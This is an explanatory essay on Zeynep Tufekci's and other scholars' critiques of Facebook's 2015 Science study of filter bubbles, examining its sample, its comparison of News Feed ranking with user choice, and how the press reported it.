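# Zeynep Tufekci's critique of Facebook's 2015 Science study on filter bubbles

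## What did Facebook's researchers report, and what did Tufekci object to?

In a study released by the journal *Science* on 7 May 2015, Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic examined how much political news from the other side reaches people on Facebook. They concluded that users' own choices limited that exposure more than Facebook's software did. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, published a critique the same day and a longer column about a week later. She largely accepted the study's numbers but argued that the researchers had studied an unusual group of users and drawn the wrong conclusion, and that most journalists had then repeated it.

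Facebook's main page at the time was the News Feed, a ranked selection of posts from a user's friends and followed pages. Few people scroll through everything, so what they saw depended heavily on the ranking algorithm, the software that determines which posts appear and in what order. It used past behaviour, such as which friends a user interacted with and which websites' links the user had clicked. Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) named the danger that people get a narrowed view of the world when algorithms select what they are likely to agree with. An echo chamber, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned about a few years earlier, can form without such software when people shut out opposing views through the company they keep and the outlets they choose. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, recalled that he and Bakshy began collecting Facebook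 data to measure filter bubbles and echo chambers, along with people's ordinary preference for agreeable news.

### From a friend's post to a click

For *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic started with 10.1 million active US users who had stated their politics on their profiles, about 4 percent of users by the critics' count. They also collected 7 million web links that US users shared between 7 July 2014 and 7 January 2015. A text classifier sorted the links into hard news (national news, politics or world affairs) and soft content such as sport, entertainment and travel, and labeled about 13 percent as hard. The researchers kept only the 226,000 hard news links shared by at least 20 users who had stated their politics, because they needed enough sharers to give each link a reliable political score.

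The study scored each link by averaging the politics of the people who shared it, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, a plain account for Facebook's research site, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) gave the example of a link with five sharers: three liberals at −1, a moderate at 0 and a conservative at +1. The link scores −2/5, which is mildly liberal. Averaged over whole websites, the method put Fox News at +0.80 and the Huffington Post at −0.65, about where most people would expect them. The score measures an article's audience rather than its slant, so a dry wire report would count as conservative if mostly conservatives shared it. The whole study tracks cross-cutting content, which is hard news shared mostly by people on the opposite political side from the viewer.

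The researchers followed these links through three stages. There were about 3.8 billion potential exposures, cases in which a user's friend had shared a hard news link, whether or not it appeared in the user's feed. The link appeared on the user's screen in 903 million cases, called exposures, and users clicked in 59 million. So roughly three quarters of the potential exposures never reached the screen, and users opened about one in fifteen of the links that did. The algorithm is not responsible for all of the unseen links, because what reaches the screen also depends on how far a person scrolls.

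At each stage, the researchers calculated the share of hard news that was cross-cutting. As a baseline, they estimated what that share would be if people got their news from random users instead of friends.

| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| From random users | 45% | 40% |
| From friends | 23% | 34% |
| On the screen | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

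The lower three rows are the rounded figures from the research-site post; the paper's figures for what friends shared are 24 and 35 percent. With either set of figures, the largest drop for liberals happens before software ranks anything, because so few of their friends share conservative news. The drop at that step is much smaller for conservatives.

The effects of ranking and clicking look small in the table, between one and four points each. The researchers also reported them as risk ratios, which divide the probability of seeing (or clicking) cross-cutting content by the same probability for agreeable content. They gave the amount by which each ratio fell below one as a percentage. For ranking, it was 8 percent for liberals and 5 percent for conservatives. For clicking, it was 6 percent for liberals and 17 percent for conservatives, after an adjustment for the position effect, which is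 that people click more on links placed higher in the feed.

An 8 percent reduction and a drop of one percentage point can describe the same event. Suppose a liberal's friends share 1,000 hard news links, 230 cross-cutting and 770 agreeable, and 25 percent of the agreeable links, about 193, appear on the screen. With an 8 percent shortfall, only 23 percent of the cross-cutting links appear, about 53. Cross-cutting links then make up 53 of the 246 links on the screen, a little under 22 percent, down from 23 percent of what friends shared. Tufekci and other critics loosely described the 8 percent as one in 13 opposing stories removed. In this example, 177 of the 230 cross-cutting links never appear, and the 8 percent measures only how much less likely they are to appear than agreeable ones.

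Few people in the study saw only news they agreed with. Bakshy and colleagues found that among users whose friends had shared at least one cross-cutting story and one agreeable story, 96 percent saw at least one cross-cutting story and 99 percent saw at least one agreeable story. The difference was larger for clicks, with 54 percent opening at least one cross-cutting story and 87 percent opening at least one agreeable story.

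### The conclusion and its wording

Averaged over liberals and conservatives, cross-cutting content made up 29.5 percent of what friends shared, 28.5 percent of what appeared on the screen, and 24.9 percent of what people clicked. (Facebook's press announcement gave 28.9 percent for the middle figure.) The study's best-known claim, that individual choices limit exposure to challenging content more than algorithms do, rests on these figures. The researchers used "individual choice" narrowly, to mean whether a user clicked on a link that was shown.

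The claim is worded more strongly in the online version than in print. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, quoted the words “we conclusively establish that on average in the context of Facebook” from the online version of 7 May. In the print version of 5 June, those words are gone and the sentence opens with “Within the population under study here”. The print version still includes the conclusion that the power to see the other side's views “lies first and foremost with individuals”.

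Among liberals, ranking accounted for a larger shortfall than individual choice did, 8 percent against 6, as the sociologist Nathan Jurgenson noted on The Society Pages the day the study came out. In its announcement, Facebook (2015) made the case for individual choice look stronger by adding friendships to it, writing that the friends people choose and the content they click on were “more important factors than News Feed ranking”.

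The researchers listed several limitations. They had studied only active users who volunteered an ideology, and Facebook's users were younger, better educated and more often female than the US population. Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family and work, so the results might not apply to Twitter or blogs, where people connect over shared topics. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of what people take in, since people can read a headline and summary in the feed without clicking. The researchers did not judge whether cross-cutting exposure is good. They disclosed that Facebook employed and funded them, and wrote that the company had not restricted the study's design or publication beyond requiring compliance with its data policy and ethics review.

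In a follow-up post later that month, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) left open whether people skip a story because it is cross-cutting, and suggested experiments to find out. This affects how to read the word “choice”, because the 17 percent shortfall among conservatives is a difference in click rates. It may come partly from topics, headlines or familiar outlets, and only partly from a wish to avoid the other side.

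According to the editors' summary in *Science*, people encountered roughly 15 percent less cross-cutting content because of ranking and clicked through to 70 percent less of it. Neither figure matches anything in the article, and the researchers' own posts about the study don't explain the discrepancy. The error is odd because the paper's main claim concerns the relative size of these two effects, and the summary's figures would make the algorithm's effect look minor by comparison.

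### The headlines and Tufekci's two replies

Much of the press reported that Facebook's algorithm was not to blame for echo chambers. Tufekci later collected three of the headlines: Wired's “Facebook Echo Chamber Isn’t Facebook’s Fault, Says Facebook”, the Verge's “Facebook says its algorithms aren’t responsible for your online echo chamber”, and Mashable's “Facebook study shows that you — not an algorithm — are your own worst enemy”. Fortune (2015) told readers who felt that their feed always agreed with them that “it’s all in your head”, and Lever's *Facebook not an information bubble, researchers conclude* (2015) reported that the findings appeared to minimize concerns about polarization. Bakshy encouraged this reading with a standard by which almost nobody lives in an echo chamber. In remarks that appear in SiliconANGLE's *Facebook study challenges the social media ‘echo chamber’ theory*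 (2015), he said that in an echo chamber one would expect no exposure to conflicting information at all.

Some articles were more careful than their headlines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Facebook to blame for making us more polarized?* has the answer “No, we are” in its title, but later in the article David Lazer, a political scientist at Northeastern University, warns that simple rules for making content engaging may also produce a bubble. Lazer had written *Does content curation by Facebook introduce ideological bias?* (2015), the commentary that *Science* published with the study.

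Tufekci, an assistant professor at Chapel Hill, had written about Facebook's algorithms and Ferguson by February 2015, before the study appeared (Technoccult, 2015). In August 2014, as protests grew in Ferguson, Missouri, her News Feed filled with the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt for research into the disease ALS. Her friends were posting furiously about Ferguson on both Facebook and Twitter, but she saw those posts only on Twitter. She came from Turkey, where the authorities repeatedly shut down social media or threatened to, and where these sites carried news that the censored mass media did not.

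Tufekci (2015), in *How Facebook’s Algorithm Suppresses Content Diversity (Modestly)*, published her first reply on Medium on the day of the study. She chose the word “modestly” herself and never claimed that the effect was large. Two other writers quoted the post that evening. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan had already published his own critique, the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study*. In a 6 p.m. update, he quoted her line “I cannot remember a worse apples to oranges comparison” and her description of placement in the feed as “a profoundly powerful gatekeeper for click-through rates”. Ingram (2015), in *Facebook ‘filter bubble’ study raises more questions than it answers*, Fortune's second and much more sceptical article of the day, quoted the apples and oranges line with slightly different wording, perhaps because Tufekci had edited the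 post in between. Ingram also quoted her analogy of a customer who asks how much trans fat is in the french fries, a new item on the menu, and is told that the hamburgers have always contained trans fat too.

The fuller argument is in the later column, now on the website of the magazine Noema, which refers to the study as having come out “last week”. Between them the two texts make five objections:

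- The authors studied only people who declare their politics, interact with hard news and log in regularly, and then drew sweeping conclusions about Facebook.
- They weighed users' well-known reluctance to click on challenging news against the effect of their own employer's software, as if these were two independent phenomena, when the one adds to the other.
- They left in an appendix a chart in which clicks drop steeply for links lower in the feed, although it is some of the best evidence of how much the algorithm matters.
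- Facebook presents the algorithm as a force of nature, or as a mere response to users' wishes, when it is a product that the company designs, keeps changing and depends on for its business.
- Journalists, impressed by a sample of 10 million, repeated the company's version and missed the finding that the algorithm does reduce opposing news.

A recent remark had provoked Tufekci's objection about forces of nature. A month earlier, Facebook's director of news and media partnerships had told a journalism conference, “It’s not that we control news feed, you control news feed”, explaining that users do so by telling the company what interests them. Tufekci replied that Facebook decides which signals users can send. They could “like” a post, for instance, but not “dislike” one. To criticize the study's overall framing, she described a washing machine that destroys one in thirteen of the garments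 people put in it. If the manufacturer's researchers also found that people take poor care of their clothes, she wrote, nobody would run a headline blaming the owners for the damage.

The New York Times first titled Farhad Manjoo's story on the study “Facebook Study Disputes Theory of Political Polarization Among Users”. Tufekci says the newspaper added a qualification about the sample and replaced the sweeping title only after she and others objected loudly on Twitter. The later headline was “Facebook Use Polarizing? Site Begs to Differ”. On 8 May, IVN's *Who You Friend on Facebook Says A Lot About Your Political Preferences* (2015) quoted a passage from the story that describes the study's subjects as more than 10 million of Facebook's “most partisan users”.

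## Does the sample support a claim about Facebook users?

Tufekci objects that findings from 10 million people may not hold for anyone else, depending on how the researchers picked them. She makes the same point with her washing machine story in Noema, in which the faulty machines all come from a small plant that makes 4 percent of the company's output. Eszter Hargittai of Northwestern University, who had recently published a paper on biases in data from social network sites, made the fullest case in a post on the group blog Crooked Timber the day the study came out. In the post, she disclosed that Facebook had funded some of her work and that one of the study's authors was a friend.

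### Who got into the study

Sandvig, in his Social Media Collective post, listed four conditions from the study's online supplement. Users had to be 18 or older, log in on at least four days out of seven, have interacted with at least one hard news link, and list a political affiliation on their profile that the researchers could interpret. The last condition excluded the most people. According to the supplement passage Hargittai quoted, 9 percent of adult US users stated an affiliation. The researchers placed the 500 most common answers on their five-point scale and dropped replies such as "other" or "I don't care", which left 46 percent of that group. This is 4.1 percent of adult US users (9 percent times 46 percent), the source of the "4 percent" in nearly every critique. Hargittai added that the true share must be lower, because the login rule removed about 30 percent of users.

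Sandvig at first took the 10.1 million users for a large representative sample. The article calls its dataset "comprehensive", and he found only in the appendices that this meant everyone on Facebook who met the study's conditions.

Dean Eckles, whom the paper thanks for feedback, replied in the Crooked Timber comments that evening that the first page of the article names the population. It does describe them as “active U.S. users who self-report their ideological affiliation”, but it omits how active they had to be and how few users report an affiliation, which readers need to know to judge how far the results carry. The researchers' post for Facebook that day did give the 9 percent figure, and it introduced the main results as holding for people who report a liberal or conservative affiliation. Another commenter pointed out that *Science* gives authors so little room that methods routinely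 end up online. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving the details out of the article, but Hargittai also objected to the final paragraph, which drew a conclusion about Facebook in general.

### Was it "sampling on the dependent variable"?

A commenter using the name krippendorf accused the researchers of an elementary mistake, sampling on the dependent variable. This means choosing cases by the outcome under study, such as looking for the causes of business success by examining only successful firms. José Marichal, who wrote *Facebook Democracy* (2012), made the same charge on The Society Pages, arguing that a study that samples only partisans will probably find people who treat news in partisan ways. Eckles asked krippendorf how the term applied and suggested drawing a causal diagram to show the problem.

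Eckles was right about the terminology. The study's outcome is how much cross-cutting content people see and click relative to agreeable content, and the researchers did not select users on that basis. The hard news condition comes closest to doing so, since it excluded anyone who ignored every political link. It probably raises some of the study's figures, such as the 54 percent of users who opened at least one opposing story.

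Another commenter, adam.smith, conceded the technical point but restated the objection in a form that is harder to answer. He wrote that the selection was not random and very plausibly introduced a strong bias. People who put a political label on their profile may respond to that label more than others do when they choose what to read. The study measures how far people's politics shape what they read, so its results for this group may differ from those for the rest of Facebook's users.

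Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Facebook has 40 million frequent users, of whom 10 million state their politics. Ranking reduces cross-cutting content by 7 percent for everyone. The 10 million are 12 percent less likely to click on a cross-cutting link than on an agreeable one, while the other 30 million, who care less about politics, are only 3 percent less likely. If everyone sees the same amount of news, the average reduction from users' choices is a little over 5 percent, which is smaller than the 7 percent from ranking. A study of the 10 million would correctly report that choice matters more than ranking among them, but ranking would matter more among Facebook's users as a whole.

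Studying more of the same kind of people would not make the sample more representative. A random sample of 10 million can measure a proportion near 30 percent to within about 0.03 percentage points, but that margin covers only chance variation, not bias in who was included. adam.smith compared the study to the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, the standard textbook example of a large but unrepresentative sample, in which more than two million returned ballots pointed to a defeat for Franklin Roosevelt, who won by a landslide. Jurgenson, on The Society Pages, called the emphasis on 10.1 million “the Big-N trick” and complained that the researchers had published no statistics comparing the people they included with those they left out.

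The writer Freddie deBoer thought the critics were holding the study to a standard that little published research meets, since researchers often have no practical way to draw a random sample. That is true, but the paper claimed too much for this to be a good defence. Researchers who use a convenience sample usually address the problem by saying whom it represents. Gateway Journalism Review took a middle position that seems about right, which is that the results do not generalize but can still be used to learn something about the kind of user who states a political preference.

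### The researchers' defence, and a number that does not add up

Bakshy's first answer was that the study was never about all users. In a remark to the Huffington Post, which Hargittai copied into her comment thread on 13 May, he accepted the figure of about 4 percent and said the team wanted to measure exposure to viewpoints. “People need to have viewpoints to do that,” he said. Hargittai replied that this assumes people with political views state them on their profiles. She had checked the accounts of some friends whose politics she knew, and none of them stated their views there. Jurgenson had noticed the same about nearly all his most politically engaged friends. These are anecdotes, but they point to a gap in Bakshy's defence, because the study may not represent politically engaged users either.

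Bakshy, Messing and Adamic defended their choice of sample more fully later in May, in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research*. They wrote that they could have examined all US adults on Facebook but chose people who identify as liberals or conservatives and regularly encounter political content, because many of the important questions about echo chambers concern that group. They said the data were not suited to estimates for the whole US public or for people without strong opinions. They also did not claim that the results held for everyone who is ideologically active and has clear preferences, and left that question to future work.

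Jurgenson had suggested inferring users' politics from what they post, which would have let the study include nearly everyone. He guessed that Facebook had avoided this for fear of headlines about swinging elections. The follow-up gives a methodological reason. What people do on Facebook depends partly on their friends and on what those friends share, so selecting people by their behaviour may produce a sample already shaped by the effect being measured. This is a good reason, though the hard news condition also selects people by behaviour. The researchers also saw problems with using surveys or voter files. People's willingness to answer a survey might depend on the politics they had been reading, and matching users to voter files would work better for some groups than for others.

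The follow-up also gave a new figure of 25 percent, or 10.1 million people, for the share of "active U.S. adults" with an identifiable left, right or centre affiliation. The share was 28.5 percent among users aged 25 to 44, and between 21 and 25 percent in the other age groups. Men (30.6 percent) stated an affiliation more often than women (21.9 percent). The share was 18.9 percent among people who logged in on 105 to 140 days of the six months, and 26.7 percent among those who logged in on more days.

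The lower login band starts at 105 days, which is four sevenths of the 184 days the study covered. So "active" here almost certainly means people who had already passed the login rule, and the 25 percent is a share of frequent users only. For the two rates to average 25 percent, nearly four fifths of these users must fall in the upper band, and the upper band's share must be slightly higher among the people in the study. Most people in the study were therefore on Facebook at least three days in four.

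It would be natural to conclude that 4 percent of all users and 25 percent of frequent users are the same 10.1 million people counted against two different totals. The totals do differ, but the 4 percent figure has a problem of its own. Sandvig put the number of Americans who had used Facebook at 200 million or more. If 4.1 percent of 200 million had a usable affiliation, that makes 8.3 million people before the login and hard news conditions remove anyone, yet the study has 10.1 million after those conditions. Working backwards from 10.1 million gives the number of users that each percentage implies:

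| If 10.1 million people are | the total is |
|---|---|
| 25% (the follow-up) | 40 million |
| 9% (all who state an affiliation) | 112 million |
| 4.1% (46% of the 9%) | 244 million |
| 2.9% (after the login rule removes 30%) | 348 million |

A total of 244 million is about the entire adult population of the United States at the time, and more than the 208 million US users in a later study of the 2020 election. A total of 348 million is more than the whole population, including children. The 9 percent row gives a believable number of adult users, so perhaps the 9 percent already counted only usable answers, or the base included dormant and duplicate accounts. The researchers wrote nothing to support either guess, and Bakshy accepted the 4 percent when a reporter put it to him. The 40 million is also hard to explain. The login rule alone would leave 140 million of Sandvig's 200 million, so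 the hard news condition presumably removed most of those, but the researchers did not report how many people it excluded.

The critics' 4 percent figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. But their argument does not depend on it, because even by the researchers' own figure, the study excluded three quarters of frequent users.

The 10.1 million also includes people who described themselves as moderates or centrists, for whom the study has no opposite side and so no cross-cutting content. The headline results cover only the liberals and conservatives, and the article does not include the number of people in each group. The New York Times phrase "most partisan users", which IVN quoted, is wrong because the researchers selected people who stated their politics, whether or not those politics were extreme.

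### Which way would the bias run?

One commenter on Hargittai's post argued that the sample's bias helps the researchers' case. If filter bubbles exist, they should be strongest among people who care enough about politics to state their views publicly, so finding plenty of opposing news in those people's feeds is strong evidence that ordinary users are not cut off from it. The follow-up gives this argument some support. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that people with a weaker stated affiliation had more cross-cutting content on average at every stage, from what their friends shared to what they themselves clicked. If the trend continues among people who state no affiliation, the study understates how much opposing news the average user sees.

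That finding is about the amount of cross-cutting content, while the disputed claim compares how much ranking and clicking each reduce it. Weaker partisans could have more cross-cutting content at every stage, even if ranking and clicking each remove a larger or smaller share of it than they do for strong partisans. The researchers did not publish separate ratios for weak and strong partisans.

People in the sample might avoid opposing articles either more or less than other Facebook users do. A Pew Research Center survey published in October 2014 found that 44 percent of consistent liberals on Facebook had blocked someone on a social networking site over a political post, compared with 31 percent of consistent conservatives and about two in ten people with mixed views. If politically committed people also avoid opposing articles more, the sample overstates the role of individual choice on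 Facebook as a whole. But the political scientist Diana Mutz told the New York Times that “People who are really into politics expose themselves to everything”, sometimes in order to mock it or argue with it. In that case, the sample would understate the role of individual choice. The ranking algorithm also learns from clicks, so any difference in clicking would probably affect ranking too.

Evidence from Twitter shows how far a politically active group can differ from users in general. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) drew a random sample of 1.5 million users. Most followed no politicians, pundits or news organizations, and those who did strongly preferred their own side. Following an account is different from clicking on a friend's link, so this study cannot supply the missing ratio for Facebook, but it makes it hard to assume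 that the ratio would be the same.

In the study, clicking reduced cross-cutting content far more than ranking did among conservatives, but slightly less than ranking did among liberals. Since the results differ between two groups who both state their politics, there is little reason to expect either result to hold for the larger number of users who do not.

### The change of wording

Hargittai, Sandvig, Jurgenson and Quartz's *Facebook’s “proof” that it’s not a political echo chamber* all quoted the online version's claim to “conclusively establish” its result, so the claim was certainly there before Bakshy and colleagues narrowed the sentence for print.

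The new sentence addresses Hargittai's main complaint and may have been added in response to her and the other critics. The timing fits, but neither the print article nor the researchers' follow-up, which appeared between the two versions, mentions a revision. The change could equally have come from an editor.

In any case, it did not reach the whole article. The print abstract still describes a study of "10.1 million U.S. Facebook users" and compares choice with ranking without qualification. The main text still omits the 9 percent figure, the login rule and the hard news condition. By 15 May, Sandvig thought the sample had taken over the discussion. People were telling him that Facebook had announced a study of cars and delivered a study of blue cars. He did not disagree, but he had also objected to comparing users' choices with the algorithm at all, and that objection would apply even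 if the study had covered every Facebook user.

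## Can the algorithm's effect be weighed against individual choice?

The same objection was central to Tufekci's case. In her Noema column, she wrote that the researchers compared users' choices with the algorithm “as if they were independently studying two natural phenomenon”. She complained that this was comparing apples and oranges, since users' choices reflect an old human habit, while the algorithm is a new product that its owner can change at any time.

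Tufekci's french fries analogy illustrates why the comparison could be irrelevant even if the numbers were right. A customer who wants to know how much trans fat the new fries add to a meal cannot learn that from the amount in the hamburgers. In her washing machine story, a manufacturer whose machine ruins clothes is still responsible even if some owners are careless. But neither analogy shows that the comparison is impossible. A laboratory could measure which food has more trans fat. Sandvig and Jurgenson went further and argued that nobody can separate users' choices from the algorithm in this way.

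### Two filters in a row

Sandvig argued in the Social Media Collective post that filtering and choice are “a sequence”, in which users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. He imagined the tobacco industry funding a study that finds smoking less dangerous than coal mining, and said that Facebook had in effect studied coal miners who smoke. He credited Cedric Langbort with the clearest name for the problem, “baseline error”. People's preference for agreeable news is the baseline, and the question is how much the algorithm adds to it.

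Jurgenson made much the same point on The Society Pages, writing that the two effects are “not either-or but additive”. Strictly speaking, they multiply. A liberal is 0.92 times as likely to see a cross-cutting link shared by a friend as an agreeable one, and 0.94 times as likely to click on it once they see it. A liberal is therefore about 0.865 times (0.92 × 0.94) as likely to both see and click on a cross-cutting link as an agreeable one.

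The combined effect can be divided between the stages even though their effects multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so on a log scale each stage accounts for a definite part of the total, whichever stage comes first.

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio after ranking | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Ratio for clicking | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.865 | 0.789 |
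| Ranking's part of the shortfall | 57% | 22% |

Sandvig was right that the filters work in sequence, but wrong that this alone rules out comparing their effects. The comparison gives opposite results for liberals and conservatives.

Tufekci wrote in Noema that the effects of ranking and clicking were “fairly similar”, which is fair for liberals (8 and 6 percent) but not for conservatives (5 and 17 percent). Pariser, whose Medium article Gizmodo republished, also called the algorithm's effect nearly as strong as people's own avoidance of opposing views, although he had just described the conservative figures as “a pretty different picture”. He was more generous to the study than most critics. The researchers had briefed him at length, and he accepted that the filter bubble effect was real but smaller than he would have guessed, at about 6 percent on average. He thought Facebook had overstated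 the importance of individual choice to the press.

In her washing machine analogy, as in her "one in 13", Tufekci mistakes a difference in likelihood for a rate of removal. A closer analogy would be a machine that returns only about a quarter of any wash, and returns coloured clothes 8 percent less often than white ones. Sandvig first wrote that conservatives would click on only 17 percent of cross-cutting news, then changed this to a little less than 30 percent after a reader's comment. Both figures are wrong. About 29 percent of the hard news that conservatives clicked on was cross-cutting, but they clicked on far less than 29 percent of the cross-cutting news they saw.

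### Who gets the credit for placement?

The chart of clicks by position mattered to Tufekci because the more a link's place in the feed determines whether people open it, the more power the algorithm has, even over links it does not hide.

The researchers estimated the 6 and 17 percent shortfalls “after adjusting for the effect of position”, according to a passage of the paper quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Does Facebook drive political polarization?* They compared cross-cutting and agreeable links as if both had appeared equally high in the feed. This is the right way to isolate a user's choice, because otherwise the estimate would attribute to users the effect of Facebook putting stories where few people click. But the ranking figure covers only whether a link reached the screen, and the clicking figure excludes the effect of placement. If the algorithm tends to put cross-cutting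 links lower among those that do reach the screen, neither figure includes the clicks they lose as a result.

In a hypothetical example, people click on 10 percent of agreeable links near the top of the feed and 5 percent of those further down. Half of the agreeable links are near the top, but only 40 percent of the cross-cutting ones are. In either position, people click on cross-cutting links 6 percent less often, so the rates are 9.4 and 4.7 percent. Overall, they click on 7.5 percent of agreeable links and about 6.6 percent of cross-cutting ones, a shortfall of roughly 12 percent. A study that adjusts for position will report only 6 percent, as the effect of individual choice. The rest of the shortfall comes from placement, and a comparison of ranking with choice leaves it out.

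The published figures are too coarse to show whether this happened. Cross-cutting content made up 22 percent of the hard news on liberals' screens and 20 percent of the hard news links they clicked. Those shares imply an unadjusted shortfall of about 11 percent, nearly twice the adjusted figure. Because both shares are rounded, the true shortfall could be anywhere from 6 to 17 percent. Placement would have had no additional effect at the low end, while at the high end the algorithm's effect on what liberals read would be more than double the reported 8 percent. The same calculation for conservatives gives about 17 percent, equal to the adjusted figure, with a range of 13 to 21.

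The critics also described the chart very differently. Tufekci saw “a precipitous drop” in clicks on lower items, while Sandvig concluded that a link at the top is about 10 to 15 percent more likely to get a click than the same link at position 40. If he meant a relative difference, clicks fall only slightly, from perhaps 7 per hundred views to 6. If he meant percentage points, the drop is very large, because users clicked on only about 7 percent of the hard news they saw. His wording suggests a relative difference, but only a difference in percentage points fits Tufekci's description.

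Even a steep drop would not measure the effect of placement alone. The algorithm puts at the top what it predicts a user will click on, so those links would get more clicks wherever they appeared. Tufekci acknowledged this, calling the pattern a combined effect of placement and of Facebook's guesses about the user. Separating the two requires changing the order of the same items. *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes* (Roth, 2019) describes an experiment in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson did this with search results. American participants read about two candidates in an Australian election and then browsed a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. Everyone had the same results, but in an order that favoured one candidate, the other or neither. Preferences shifted towards the candidate whom the order favoured. This is evidence that order can matter apart from content,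 though the effect may be much smaller on committed partisans reading news from friends, since most of the participants presumably knew little about Australian politics.

Advertisers could also pay for some positions in the feed. Jurgenson found a passage in the study's appendix stating that certain positions, particularly the second, often went to sponsored content, which could include links friends had shared. The researchers kept these links in the analysis and noted that they seemed to match users' politics more closely than other links did, but did not investigate further. So the ranking effect includes some influence from advertisers, which fits Tufekci's description of the feed as a commercial product.

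### Choices that feed the ranking, and rankings that feed the choices

Multiplying the ratios treats each stage as fixed, but on Facebook each one affects the others over time. Because the algorithm used people's past clicks, some of the ranking effect is a delayed result of their choices. Sandvig mentioned in a footnote that the user and the algorithm form a system with at least two feedback loops, which makes it hard to say how much of the outcome is due to either.

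A defender of Facebook can argue that users caused the 8 percent reduction, since the algorithm learned from their behavior. Tufekci would reply that the company decided to let a small preference determine what people see next. The study's figures don't fit the defender's argument very well. If the algorithm simply copied users' reluctance to click, it should have reduced cross-cutting news more for conservatives, who were much more reluctant. Instead, the reduction was larger for liberals. One possible reason is that the ranking also depended on how much users interacted with particular friends, and liberals may have had little contact with their few conservative friends. The researchers did not test this.

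Jurgenson suggested that ranking also changes what people post. Users want likes, and posts that get few of them reach fewer people. If cross-cutting stories do badly in the feed, users may stop sharing them. He gave no data, but if he is right, the algorithm would reduce the supply of cross-cutting news from friends, which the study uses as the baseline for measuring the algorithm's effect.

Friendships raise a similar problem on a larger scale. *Measuring online social bubbles* treats friends, ranking and clicking as three filters that together reduce challenging news by more than 25 percent for conservatives and close to 50 percent for liberals, compared with news from random users. On the same log scale, with the rounded shares in the research-site post, friends account for about five sixths of this combined reduction among liberals and about half among conservatives. Ranking accounts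 for roughly a tenth or less in both groups.

Given these numbers, the comparison depends largely on whether friendships are attributed to individual choice or to an algorithm. In its announcement, Facebook counted them as individual choices. Most Facebook friendships do begin offline, but the company's People You May Know software also suggests whom to add. If those suggestions tend to connect people with similar politics, part of the largest reduction in opposing news comes from an algorithm that the study did not examine. If they lead people beyond their immediate circle, the software may have increased the supply of opposing news instead. Roth cites research on the blogging platform Tumblr in which recommendations pointed users to accounts further from their own neighbourhood than the ones they found themselves. Tumblr users follow blogs rather than befriend classmates, so this is only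 weak evidence about Facebook.

### The case for the comparison

The researchers' comparison is easiest to defend as a description of stages. An employer can work out in which round of hiring the most women drop out, even though the final interviewers meet only those who passed the earlier rounds. Roth reads the study this way, as three filters in sequence. People choose their friends and the pages they follow, the algorithm selects from what those sources publish, and people choose what to click on. He thinks the algorithm may mostly “read our mind” rather than change it, by selecting from a huge supply of posts roughly what users would have picked anyway.

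But the employer can't tell from its figures whom it would hire without the first round. Roth recognizes the same limitation in a footnote, where he writes that to settle the matter, the researchers would have needed to compare what people read with and without the algorithm. Suppose that ranking barely changes the proportion of opposing news but picks the agreeable stories that a user will find hardest to resist. The user then clicks mostly on those, and the study attributes the result to individual choice. Adjusting for position does not correct for which stories the algorithm picks.

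The researchers seem to have known that this was unsettled. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* listed among its open questions how changes to ranking algorithms and user interfaces affect people's selection of agreeable news, and noted that many of its questions would need experiments. This is difficult to reconcile with the study's online version, which had said earlier the same month that it “conclusively” established the greater role of individual choice. A description of one company's feed over six months could not establish this about algorithms in general. Pariser pointed out that Facebook's video and Trending features became much more prominent during those six months, and the averages do not show what difference they made.

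Messing conceded much of this eight years later. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he wrote that the claim about choices and algorithms had ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations and “swept aside” how far a website's design structures what people do there, although his own dissertation had shown that design had a substantial influence. The concession is more credible because the post mainly argues that a newer study overstated the filter bubble. It also supports Tufekci's central complaint better than any of the percentages do, because Facebook decides which friends to suggest and how to design its pages, and the study had left those decisions out or counted them as individual choice.

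### Who decides what counts as a choice?

The engineer in charge of the feed had said that Facebook did not want “editorial judgment” over its content. Tufekci argues more broadly that the company's designers shape the feed anyway, because they decide which choices users can express and what the software does with them. Many users did not know this was happening. Tufekci cites a small American study in which 62.5 percent of participants had no idea that an algorithm controlled their feed, in *How News Flows on Social Media*, an excerpt from her 2017 book *Twitter and Tear Gas*. Some people thought their friends were ignoring them when the software had not shown the friends their posts. Sandvig concluded that weighing the algorithm against individual choice compares things people knowingly do with a process that Facebook designed without their knowledge.

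Tufekci's main example was the Ferguson protests of August 2014. They dominated her Twitter feed, which was still chronological, but not her Facebook feed. She wondered whether her Facebook friends were not interested, so she switched Facebook to a chronological feed and found that some of them were posting about the protests. Facebook kept switching her back to the ranked feed, which made it hard to check thoroughly.

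The excerpt gives a plausible mechanism by which the algorithm could have reduced the reach of posts about Ferguson. Facebook's main signal was the “Like” button, and few people want to “like” a story about a teenager's death. The Ice Bucket Challenge was easy to like, and it also produced videos, comments and mentions of friends' names, all of which raised a post's ranking. The Ferguson posts got fewer likes, so the algorithm showed them to fewer people. Fewer people then had the chance to like or share them, which reduced their reach further. Tufekci called this “an algorithmic spiral of silence”. She did not suspect a plot by Facebook's staff, and thought it made no difference whether they sympathized with the protesters.

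Tufekci's switch to the chronological feed is the best evidence because it compares the same friends' posts with and without ranking, as Roth wanted. But it covers one person's feed on one occasion. Other people reported the same thing, and an internal document that Facebook released in May 2016 showed that the Ice Bucket Challenge had overwhelmed the feed in August 2014 while Ferguson trailed. Tufekci calls the document an indirect confirmation, but it would look much the same if people had posted far more about ice buckets than about Ferguson.

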